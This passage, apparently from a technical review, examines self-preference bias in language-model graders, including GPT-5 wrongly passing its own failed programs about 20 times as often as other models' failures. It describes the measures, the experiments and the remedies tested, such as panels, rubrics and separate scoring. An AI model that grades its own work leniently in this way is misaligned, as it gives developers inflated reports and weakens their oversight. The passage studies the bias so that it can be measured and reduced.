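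The size of the bias depended on what the graders were scoring. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves most on logical correctness, while Llama 3 8B was especially harsh on its own answers when scoring faithfulness to the source text. Most graders also showed more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries. A single figure for a grader can therefore hide large differences, or even biases in opposite directions.

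This method needs human scores that measure quality well. If the annotators miss a real strength in an answer and the model that wrote it gives a higher score for that strength, the regression counts the difference as self-preference. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, averaged only 0.28. Most answers scored highly, which tends to lower such measures. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with scores from graders in other model families.

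The regression also assumes that graders and people share every bias except self-preference. Suppose a grader rewards length more than people do, but its own answers are short. The lower scores it gives short answers would offset some of its self-preference, and the estimate would be too low. Adding length to the regression hardly changed the results in this dataset, but tone or formatting could cause the same problem.

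### The AI Security Institute's model of graders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, offers a more general framework. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, estimate the quality of the models and the biases of their graders at the same time:

score ~ OrderedLogistic(φ, c)

φ = β₀ + β₁[grader] + β₂ · model + β₃[grader, model]

φ is the grader's underlying assessment, which the framework treats as continuous. The cutpoints c divide it into the scores the grader can give. An assessment between the third and fourth cutpoints, for instance, becomes a score of 4. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, so moving from 9 to 10 can require a larger improvement than moving from 5 to 6. This suits graders that bunch their scores near the top of the scale, where an ordinary average would understate differences.

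β₁ is the grader's leniency and β₂ captures how good the model's answers are in general. Self-preference appears in β₃, the extra credit one grader gives one model. If grader A likes model A's answers more than grader B does, after allowing for how lenient each grader is, β₃ will show it. The method is Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values for each coefficient. In the paper's worked example, the estimates pointed towards self-preference but the ranges partly overlapped, and Dubois and colleagues advise collecting more data in that case.

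All the examples in the paper use simulated scores, so they demonstrate the method but provide no evidence about how biased real graders are. The method's main assumption is that any effect specific to one grader and one model is preference. A grader that can't detect the kind of mistake it tends to make will therefore get a positive β₃ for its own answers, just as it would if it favoured them. Including human graders helps to show which verdicts are wrong, but not why the grader got them wrong.

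### Testing blinding or a rubric

Testing whether a rubric reduces self-preference requires measuring how often the grader picks the third model's wrong answers, as well as its own, both before and after the rubric is added. Suppose that in the invented example, a rubric reduces how often the grader picks its own wrong answer from 40% to 24%, and the third model's wrong answer from 36% to 21%. The rate for its own answer has fallen by 16 points, but the gap between the two rates has only narrowed from 4 points to 3. The rubric has made the grader much more accurate but has only slightly reduced its self-preference. This is likely to happen with any rubric that contains part of the answer, such as "names the toxic gas".

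Raw and adjusted figures can move in different directions. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* reported that graders show less self-preference when they write out their reasoning before the verdict, and Roytburg and colleagues retested this with five graders. On general knowledge, reasoning raised the average raw figure from 56% to 60% but lowered the adjusted figure from 12.8 points to 2.7. On mathematics, the raw figure barely changed, while the adjusted figure rose from 2.1 points to 8.5. The runs with and without reasoning covered different numbers of questions, so the sizes of these changes are approximate, but the raw figures alone would have led to the wrong conclusion on both tasks.

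Blinding raises fewer problems of this kind, because deleting a name doesn't help the grader solve the question. Rewriting an answer might help the grader if the new wording makes an error easier to see. The developer should therefore apply the same treatment to the stand-in's answers as to the grader's own.

The questions and answers should also stay the same throughout. An answer key or human verdicts should determine in advance which answers are wrong, because otherwise the set of "harmful" cases would change with the prompt. If the rubric replaces a ten-point scale with pass-or-fail criteria, the gap in points before the change can't be compared with the gap in pass rates after it. Converting both sets of grades into rankings of the same answers avoids this problem, as does using a statistical model with cutpoints.

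To distinguish a 40% error rate from a 36% one with a 90% chance of success, such a test would need about 3,100 questions that the grader got wrong, if the grader's verdicts on the two wrong answers were independent. Grading both answers to the same question usually reduces that number, and so does recording the grader's probabilities instead of its votes. Detecting a fall in the gap from 4 points to 3 would still take many times more questions. A more practical starting point is a grader and task with a large adjusted bias, such as Llama 3.3 70B on general knowledge, because a developer can't tell whether a measure reduces self-preference in a grader that has almost none.

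## Self-preference under pass-or-fail rubrics

Graders can show self-preference even with a pass-or-fail rubric, which should leave little room for it. If the criterion is "contains no commas", the grader only has to look for commas, and it shouldn't matter who wrote the answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested graders on criteria that a program can also check, so they knew which verdicts were wrong. Most graders passed their own failing answers more often than other models' failing answers, in one case 20 times as often.

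### Twelve graders and three benchmarks

The graders were three Gemma 3 models from Google, two Llama 4 models from Meta, three Qwen 3 models from Alibaba, OpenAI's GPT-5 and its open model GPT-oss-120B, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered the prompts in each benchmark, then graded the answers of all twelve.

IFEval tests whether a model follows simple instructions, such as avoiding commas or writing in lower case. It has 541 prompts containing 834 instructions, and each instruction is a criterion. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and its criteria are the tests that a correct program must pass. Pombal and colleagues used 177 problems with about 5,800 tests. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health and 48,562 criteria written by doctors. No program can check those criteria, so the HealthBench results depend on a majority vote of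 models instead of known correct verdicts.

The published grader prompt contains the conversation, a criterion and an instruction to decide whether the last reply meets the criterion. It doesn't name the model that wrote the reply, so if the results show self-preference, hiding names can't remove it.

### The overestimation rate and the self-preference ratio

A grader overestimates an answer when it marks a failed criterion as met. For grader J and author G, the overestimation rate is:

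O(J, G) = failed criteria in G's answers that J marks as met / all failed criteria in G's answers

The self-preference ratio compares a grader's rate for its own answers with its rate for unrelated models:

ratio(J) = O(J, J) / average of O(J, G) over all models G outside J's family

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The denominator is a control, much like the evaluator quality baseline. Pombal and colleagues exclude models related to the grader from the denominator, because favouritism towards them would make the grader look less biased towards itself.

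The ratio can be large even when the error rates are small. On HealthBench, GPT-5 passed 8.3% of the criteria its own answers had failed and 5.4% of those that unrelated models' answers had failed, for a ratio of 1.54. Gemma 3 4B passed 56.1% and 48.4%, for a ratio of 1.16, yet the gap between its two rates was larger, at 7.7 points compared with 2.9 for GPT-5. The ratio also has a low ceiling for lenient graders. On IFEval, Gemma 3 4B passed 95.8% of the instructions that unrelated models had failed. Its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own failures, so its ratio of 1.03 is weak evidence of whether it is biased.

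The table gives the ratios for all three benchmarks, along with the underlying rates for LiveCodeBench.

| Grader | IFEval ratio | LiveCodeBench: own failed tests passed | LiveCodeBench: others' failed tests passed | LiveCodeBench ratio | HealthBench ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 0.96 |
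| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03 |
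| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.12 |

### GPT-5's failed programs

GPT-5's ratio of 20.15 on LiveCodeBench is partly due to its very low error rate for unrelated models, but its gap of 36 points is also the largest in the table. Its programs failed 337 tests, and as a grader it marked 128 of those tests as passed. Those mistakes alone would raise its pass rate from 94.2% to about 96.4%.

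GPT-5 was still 97% accurate as a grader on this benchmark. Verdicts on its own failed tests make up less than half a percent of the roughly 70,000 it gave, so it could get more than a third of them wrong and barely change its overall accuracy. A developer who picks a grader by its accuracy on a mixed set of answers would not notice this problem.

The failures of a strong model may simply be harder to spot. GPT-5 fails few tests, and those failures probably involve subtle errors that any grader could miss. Pombal and colleagues checked this by calculating the twelve graders' average accuracy on each program. GPT-5's failures were indeed harder to judge: about 65% of its failed tests came from programs on which the graders averaged below 70% accuracy, compared with 19% of Gemma 3 4B's.

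They then recalculated the ratio among programs of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in four of the five difficulty bands where it had failures to judge, but was zero in the easiest band because GPT-5 passed none of its own failed tests there. In another check, they kept only the tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 passed its own failures 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7.1 times as often as GPT-oss-120B's and 12.3 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. These figures come from 209 to 247 tests each and have wide margins of error (3.1 to 12.8 for the comparison with Claude), but all are clearly above 1.

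Difficulty therefore explains a good part of the 20-fold ratio, but a large effect remains. Some of it may again come from the grader's beliefs, since GPT-5 may misread a problem the same way when writing a program and when grading it. Ruling this out would require programs from other models that return the same wrong output.

The results for GPT-oss-120B fit this explanation. It wrongly passed GPT-5's answers on failed tests about nine times as often as those of unrelated models, and its own answers six times as often. Self-preference alone would not make it more lenient with GPT-5 than with itself. But two models from the same company may well misread problems in the same way, and GPT-5's errors are harder to find.

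There is also some evidence that recognition contributes to self-preference. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open models whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the graders' own programs that they claimed and 0.72 for those they didn't. The figures were 1.01 and 0.78 on HealthBench, and 1.16 and 1.09 on IFEval. But St. Amand and colleagues showed that models often claim the text they prefer, so a grader may claim a program because it thinks the program is correct.

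### Weaker results on simple instructions

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but most could be due to chance. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but it failed only 32 instructions. When grading its own answers, it passed seven of those failures. It would have passed about five at its error rate for unrelated models, a difference of about two verdicts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. The evidence is stronger for Qwen 3 235B (1.30, interval 1.11 to 1.48) and Gemma 3 27B (1.08, interval 1.02 to 1.14).

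According to the paper's abstract, graders can be up to 50% more likely to wrongly pass an output on a criterion it failed when the output is their own. That figure is GPT-5's ratio on IFEval, and it is among the least certain ratios in the study. The LiveCodeBench results are much better evidence that exact criteria don't remove self-preference.

The effect may be so much larger for code because even an exact criterion can be hard to apply. Checking a text for commas takes no judgement, but working out whether a program passes a test means tracing it step by step, which gives the grader many chances to repeat the author's mistake.

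More reasoning did not reduce self-preference on IFEval. At its default setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 84% accurate and had a ratio of 0.98. With low reasoning effort turned on, its accuracy rose to 92% and its ratio to 1.56. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.47 and 1.71 at every level of effort. A ratio can rise because the grader makes fewer mistakes about other models, so Claude may have graded all models more fairly in absolute terms, but it improved less on its own answers than on the others.

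### Rubrics compared with other formats

Pombal and colleagues also had the nine open models grade the IFEval answers in four formats:

- one criterion per prompt
- all the criteria for an answer in one prompt, with a separate verdict on each
- direct scoring, in which the grader reports the fraction of criteria met, such as "2/3"
- pairwise comparison, with each pair shown in both orders

Pombal and colleagues compared the formats on pairs in which one answer had met fewer instructions than the other, and counted how often the grader failed to pick the one that met fewer as the worse answer. Pairwise comparison showed clearly more self-preference than the rubric formats, while direct scoring did about as well as rubrics. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a grader can identify and favour its own answer more easily when it sees that answer next to another model's. This would explain the result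 for direct scoring, which, like the rubric formats, shows the grader one answer at a time.

Graders showed slightly more self-preference when they graded one criterion at a time than when they graded all of them together. The proposed explanation, which the study did not test, is that a narrow question makes it easier for a grader to explain away a failure in its own answer. Grading the criteria together, however, risks rubric interference.

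With one criterion per prompt, most mistakes produced a false tie instead of a false win. When GPT-5 overrated its own losing answer, it scored the two answers as equal 97% of the time. Most IFEval prompts have only one or two instructions, so a single wrong verdict is often enough to make the scores equal. A false tie distorts a ranking less than a reversed result does, but it still gives the worse answer too much credit.

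All four formats included the same criteria, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a developer adds a rubric to a prompt that had none. Ansari and colleagues tested this in their study of clinical questions. Their graders scored eight answers from 0 to 5 for accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and then ranked them. For 100 of the 620 questions, chosen at random, the graders also ranked the same answers without any criteria. The graders placed their own answers 1.22 positions too high with the rubric and 1.26 without it. The two sets of rankings agreed on which answer was better in 91.5% of pairs.

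Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. This goes further than their data, since they tested only one, very general rubric. A question such as "How factually accurate is the response?" adds little to what a grader would consider anyway, and the prompt allowed the graders to rank the answers differently from their own scores. The result shows that a list of broad qualities is not enough to control self-preference.

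### Medical answers

HealthBench's criteria are much more specific. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study that used them to grade Google's AI Overviews, breaks them down for 3,474 answers. The median answer had 12 criteria. Doctors wrote 85% of the criteria, each for a single conversation, and the rest came from a shared set. About 30% were negative, meaning they described something a good answer should avoid. Each criterion has a positive or negative weight, which the grader doesn't see.

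For each grader and author, Pombal and colleagues calculated how far the grader's score for the author was above the reference score on a 100-point scale. They then subtracted the grader's average difference across all twelve authors, so that a lenient grader would not appear biased merely because it was lenient. Without such a correction, GPT-5.6 Terra would have looked harsh towards itself in the experiment by Ansari and colleagues. It scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did on the five-point scale, yet ranked them above 93.7% of rival answers.

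GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4.6 points. On the same measure, nine of the other eleven graders underrated GPT-5, and the two Claude models overrated it by 1 to 2 points. GPT-5 led the reference ranking by 8 points, so the bonus did not change its rank. Models lower in the ranking were closer together, and a bonus of that size would have lifted the fifth-placed model to third.

Gemma 3 4B gave itself a bonus of 10.9 points, the largest in the study. Some of this probably comes from poor grading. The smaller graders tended to overrate weak models and underrate strong ones, as one would expect if they had trouble telling good answers from bad. Six other graders, including both Llama models, gave Gemma 3 4B between 3 and 5 points too much, so perhaps 6 to 8 points are specific to Gemma grading itself.

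Other families showed no such bias. Llama 4 Maverick passed 17.0% of the criteria its own answers had failed and 24.1% of those that unrelated models' answers had failed, a ratio of 0.71. Llama 4 Scout's ratio was 0.80, and the two Claude models' ratios were 0.90 and 0.93. Scout gave itself a bonus of 2.6 points, but several unrelated graders gave it a larger one. In a regression that pooled all twelve graders, self-preference was indistinguishable from zero because some graders favoured themselves, others were hard on themselves, and the effects cancelled out. Self-preference on HealthBench therefore varies by grader, and a developer has to measure it for the one in use.

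### Negative criteria and sensitive topics

The same regression shows which kinds of criteria increase self-preference. It used about 212,000 verdicts from 400 conversations and adjusted for each grader's leniency and each conversation's difficulty. The odds ratios below show how much more a property of a criterion raises the odds of overestimation when a grader judges its own answer than when it judges another model's.

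| Property of the criterion | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |
| Theme: communication | 6.53 | 1.13 to 37.7 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.15 | 1.18 to 3.92 |
| Theme: global health | 2.14 | 1.11 to 4.12 |
| Theme: complex responses | 1.51 | 1.12 to 2.04 |

A negative criterion for the bleach question might be "suggests that mixing the two is harmless". The grader has to report whether the answer does this, and if it misses the fault, it scores the answer too high. Pombal and colleagues suggest that graders are more reluctant to penalise their own answers for a fault than to credit them for a merit. The effect is real but small, at 8% higher odds. Rewriting every negative criterion as a positive one would be a lot of work for such a small gain, and the researchers did not test whether it helps.

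The estimated effect of the communication theme on self-preference is large, but its interval is so wide that the true effect could be close to zero. A theme is the situation a criterion addresses. HealthBench also sorts criteria by the quality the grader is checking, and the "communication quality" category had no effect on self-preference (odds ratio 0.97). The evidence is stronger for the emergency referrals theme, where a grader must decide whether an answer urges the patient strongly enough to seek help. The length of a criterion made no clear difference.

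### A majority vote as the reference

The HealthBench figures depend on a reference set by the majority vote of five models: GPT-oss-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the largest grader from each of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each of these models therefore helped to set the standard that Pombal and colleagues used to judge it. If GPT-oss-120B wrongly passes its own answer and two others agree, the reference treats that pass as correct.

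Pombal and colleagues measured the effect of this by rebuilding each grader's reference without its family's vote. GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26, so it had appeared neutral only because its family's vote was in the reference. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67. The Llama and Claude ratios hardly changed, which makes their lack of self-preference more convincing.

Leaving out a family doesn't help if the remaining models make the same mistake. Compared with doctors' verdicts, four of the five voters had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "unmet" verdicts) between 0.61 and 0.68, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5 could also be right where the majority is wrong, and the calculation would then count its correct verdict as self-preference. This probably doesn't explain all of GPT-5's measured bias, because the bias is larger on LiveCodeBench, where the correct verdicts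 are known.

Doctors would be a better reference, but they disagree too. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors on 34 shared criteria. The doctors split on 22.5% of cases, which limits how exact any reference for these criteria can be. Differences in how strict they were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and most of the disagreement was over borderline answers. GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, reaches a macro F1 of 0.709 and agrees with doctors about as well as they agree with one another.

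A grader can judge every criterion correctly and still give the wrong grade, because the criteria cover only what the rubric's writers anticipated. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one medical error into each of a set of answers and changed nothing else. HealthBench scores often stayed the same, even though clinicians who reviewed a sample judged that about 80% of the errors would change a diagnosis or treatment.

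### What a panel of graders adds

Other graders can outvote a grader that favours its own answers. Pombal and colleagues formed a panel from the largest model in each family and took the majority verdict on each criterion. The table compares each member's ratio on LiveCodeBench with the panel's ratio for that member's programs.

| Author of the programs | Ratio when grading itself | Ratio when the panel grades it |
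| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The first four reductions are statistically significant, but the small increase for Qwen is not. On IFEval, the panel lowered GPT-5's ratio from 1.47 to 1.10, but none of the changes on that benchmark was significant.

The panel still passed GPT-5's failures 4.18 times as often as those of unrelated models, although GPT-5 had only one of the five votes. At least two other graders must have made the same mistake each time, so GPT-5 favouring itself can't explain most of this ratio, which probably reflects how hard its errors are to find. Dividing 20.15 by 4.18 gives about 5, close to the lowest ratio for tests that both models had failed. The calculation is rough because GPT-5's own vote raises the panel's figure somewhat.

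Graders also share mistakes on easier material. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all twelve answer-writing models had failed. The only correct verdict on these criteria is "fail", so any agreement beyond chance must come from shared errors. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, a task for which 100 people had labelled every item. The number of effective votes is:

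n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is 2.18, so the nine graders provided about as much information as two independent ones. The panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member was 71.8% accurate. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent graders of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together.

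A larger panel adds little. Five graders provided 1.96 effective votes in Kohli's experiment. When Li, Yu and Li used 32 graders on the same kind of task in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), they got only about two. They improved both accuracy and diversity by replacing one or two of the strongest graders with weaker models that made different mistakes. Copies of one model add even less, since they tend to make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), errors in panels made up of a single Qwen3 model had a correlation of at least 0.94.

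These results limit how much a panel can improve accuracy more than how much it can reduce self-preference. The other members can outvote a biased grader as long as they don't share its bias, even if they make many of the same mistakes elsewhere. The panel's make-up therefore matters, because two members from one family would both favour that family's answers. Awuni and colleagues found that a grader from the same family raised an answer's support by 6.7 percentage points on average. That is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking.

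Pombal and colleagues also ran a regression on all 2,497 possible panels of two to six graders to find out which properties reduce self-preference. It can't show this because it predicts the average of the members' individual ratios, not the ratio of their joint vote. In the regression, more accurate members had higher ratios, probably because they make few mistakes about other models, which makes the denominator of their ratio small.

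A stricter rule is to bar models from voting on answers from their own family. This removes the most obvious source of bias, but different panels then grade different models, and a model loses lenient votes if other models in its family are lenient graders. A developer who uses this rule should first adjust for each grader's general leniency.

### Dropping criteria on which graders disagree

Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference on IFEval fell when they removed the criteria on which the twelve graders agreed least. This filter uses only the graders' votes, so a developer can apply it without knowing the right verdicts.

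Graders disagree most where grading is hard, so the filter makes a benchmark easier and may remove the criteria that separate good models from very good ones. It also keeps any criterion on which the graders make the same mistake. In medicine, it could remove important criteria. The doctors studied by Borgohain and Mariathas disagreed on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, more than the average, and graders also favour their own answers on this theme. If graders disagree there too, the filter would discard criteria about whether a patient should go to hospital.

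Low agreement is a better reason to examine a case than to delete a criterion. The criterion explained at most 7% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed, and nearly all the rest depended on the individual case. Genuine medical uncertainty had no effect, but missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement. In those cases, the developer can add the missing information to the question and keep the criterion.

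## Scoring each quality separately

A grader asked for five scores may not judge each quality separately, because one impression of the answer can pull all the scores in the same direction. This is called the halo effect. To reduce it, researchers have told the grader to choose a winner on each quality before giving a verdict, or have made a separate call to the grader for each quality.

### One impression behind several scores

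In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in army officers' ratings of their men for physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings for different qualities were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be. An officer who thought well of a man overall seemed to rate him higher on everything, even his physique.

A language-model grader that returns five scores in one reply has a further source of halo, because each score becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. If it first gives the cheerful answer about bleach and vinegar 9 out of 10 for tone, it may be less likely to give it a 2 for safety. Scoring each quality in a separate call prevents this influence, but not the halo Thorndike described.

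A high correlation between scores is weak evidence of a halo effect, because an author who knows the subject will often write an answer that is both accurate and clear. Researchers can get better evidence by subtracting the part of the correlation that the quality of the answers explains, or by scoring the same answers while changing which criteria appear together in the prompt.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

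A halo effect could also spread self-preference from one score to another. A grader that favours the familiar style of its own answer might also score that answer higher for accuracy and logic. Yang and colleagues tested a remedy, but first they needed a measure of self-preference that did not penalise a model for writing good answers.

Twenty models each answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote none of them, scored all 2,000 answers for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

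Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good answers by other models. Every pair appeared in both orders, and a choice counted only if the grader made it both times. For a baseline, the grader compared equal answers by two other models, one of which the experimenters had designated in advance as the target. The self-preference score is:

β = (share of pairs in which the grader picks its own answer both times) − (share of other pairs in which it picks the target both times)

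LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, so its score is +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and the target in 42.2%, for a score of −0.229.

A score near zero could simply mean that the grader can't tell good answers from bad. Yang and colleagues therefore gave each grader 100 pairs whose quality scores were at least 2.5 points apart. The table lists the 13 graders that chose the better answer at least 80% of the time.

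| Grader | Picked its own answer | Picked the target | Self-preference | Correct on clear-cut pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 | 81% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +0.124 | 85% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 49.9% | 39.9% | +0.100 | 85% |
| Qwen3 235B | 50.4% | 41.5% | +0.090 | 86% |
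| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 | 82% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 31.4% | 35.7% | −0.043 | 85% |
| Kimi Dev 72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −0.117 | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 | 84% |
| Hunyuan A13B | 23.6% | 38.8% | −0.152 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 | 84% |

Skill at grading did not predict fairness. The two DeepSeek models in the table were equally accurate, but only the newer one clearly favoured its own answers. A grader's bias can also change with the task. Of the 20 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the harshest on its own answers here, yet in the experiment by Pombal and colleagues it wrongly passed its own failed programs 1.78 times as often as those of unrelated models.

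The scores of the other seven graders mean little. Llama 3.2 3B had a score of −0.001, which looks neutral, but it picked its own answer both times in only 0.7% of pairs and the target both times in 0.7%. Its choices depended almost entirely on the order of the answers. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were right on only 51% and 55% of the clear-cut pairs, even though both are capable reasoning models. The prompt required a single letter with no explanation, which may not have suited them.

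The measure itself has two problems. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin within which answers count as equal in quality. Also, if they underrate a model's answers, that model will look biased when it correctly prefers its own. A check against human judgment was fairly reassuring. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and the groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs, even though Yang and colleagues had chosen close cases.

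The baseline is a bigger problem. Yang and colleagues intend it to remove any general preference for long answers or a certain style, but their definition includes each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target. Whenever the grader picks the same answer in both orders, exactly one of those two entries counts, whatever the reason for the choice. The baseline is therefore half the share of pairs on which the grader is consistent. A grader that favors long answers and also writes them would get a positive score, even if it had no additional preference for its own answers.

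### Five choices and a majority vote

The remedy is a pairwise prompt that asks the grader to judge separately which answer is more relevant, more accurate, deeper, more logical and clearer. The answer that wins at least three of the five comparisons wins overall. A familiar style might help an answer win on clarity, but it should have less influence on the accuracy judgment.

Yang and colleagues tried this with the four graders that had the highest self-preference scores: LongCat, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. Self-preference fell for all four, by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09, so the average drop for the other three must have been only about 10% to 19%, depending on how Yang and colleagues calculated the 31.5%. Asking the graders to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict did not reliably help, and sometimes slightly increased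 self-preference.

The paper describes two baselines for this comparison. According to its methods section, the original grader scored each answer alone, from 0 to 10 on each of the five qualities, which would leave it open to halo. But the starting values in the results, such as LongCat's 0.307, come from the pairwise test, in which the grader returned a single letter. The 31.5% figure therefore almost certainly comes from comparing two pairwise prompts. It isn't evidence that forced choices reduce halo among separate scores, because the original prompt didn't ask for separate scores.

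The prompt printed in the paper also does not match the described remedy. It lists the five questions, but then instructs the grader to decide on "overall quality" and output only one letter. A grader that follows these instructions never writes down its five choices, so there are no votes to count. Unless the experiment used a different prompt, it tested whether mentioning five qualities reduces self-preference. Mentioning them is a much weaker remedy than taking a majority vote.

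Yang and colleagues report that accuracy on the clear-cut pairs stayed comparable, but they give no figures. Those pairs are easy, so accuracy could have fallen on closer pairs without falling on these. The self-preference score can also fall without any gain in fairness. Suppose the grader chooses consistently in a share c of all pairs and picks its own answer in a share s of those. The score is then c(s − ½). If the longer prompt makes the grader's choice depend more often on the order of the answers, c falls, and the score falls with it even if s stays the same.

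The experiment also did not include any grader that scores its own answers too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B both do this and need correcting as much as Gemma does, but the experiment does not show whether using five questions would make their scores for their own answers fairer.

### Halo in essay grading

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo directly by treating language models like human examiners. He registered his hypotheses in advance and had 12 models from four providers grade essays, including 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The exam's rubric has five qualities, each scored out of 200.

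His method predicts every score from the quality of the essay, the strictness of the grader and the difficulty of the quality being scored. The residual is the difference between the actual score and the predicted one. If a grader's residuals on different qualities tend to rise and fall together, its scores share something that the essay's overall quality does not explain. The method measures halo as the average correlation between these residuals.

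It averaged 0.264 across the 12 graders, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. Trained human raters of English essays averaged 0.148. The models' average was 0.116 higher, just over the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. However, the people and the models graded different essays, in different languages and with different rubrics.

Sunkavalli then had the models score the same English essays as the people, on the same qualities, and analysed all the scores together. This comparison gave the opposite result to the previous one.

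| Essay set | Halo in model graders | Halo in the two human raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters, but this doesn't establish that people are worse. The human raters' halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed their scores alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when he included the models' scores. One likely reason for the rise is that the combined analysis estimates an essay's quality mainly from the models' scores, since there are far more of them. A person who disagrees with the models about the whole essay will then differ from that estimate in the same direction on every quality, which looks like halo. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, and notes that he might not have run the second comparison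 if the first had gone against his hypothesis.

The test of separate calls is more useful to developers. When six of the cheaper models scored each quality in its own call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. Kohli's formula for the number of effective votes on a panel gives a rough estimate that five scores carry as much information as about 2.2 independent ones at a residual correlation of 0.31, and about 3.0 at 0.16. The five scores are therefore still far from independent even with separate calls. This test was not part of the registered plan.

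Separate calls also don't remove differences in strictness between graders, which were large. On the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below it, although all 12 models' scores correlated with the human scores about equally well (0.47 to 0.56). With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on those of Nova Lite, a strict grader. Correcting Nova Lite's average with 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed. A developer who sets a minimum score for safety or accuracy has the same problem, and needs human-scored examples to choose the threshold.

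### Overall verdicts that don't follow from the scores

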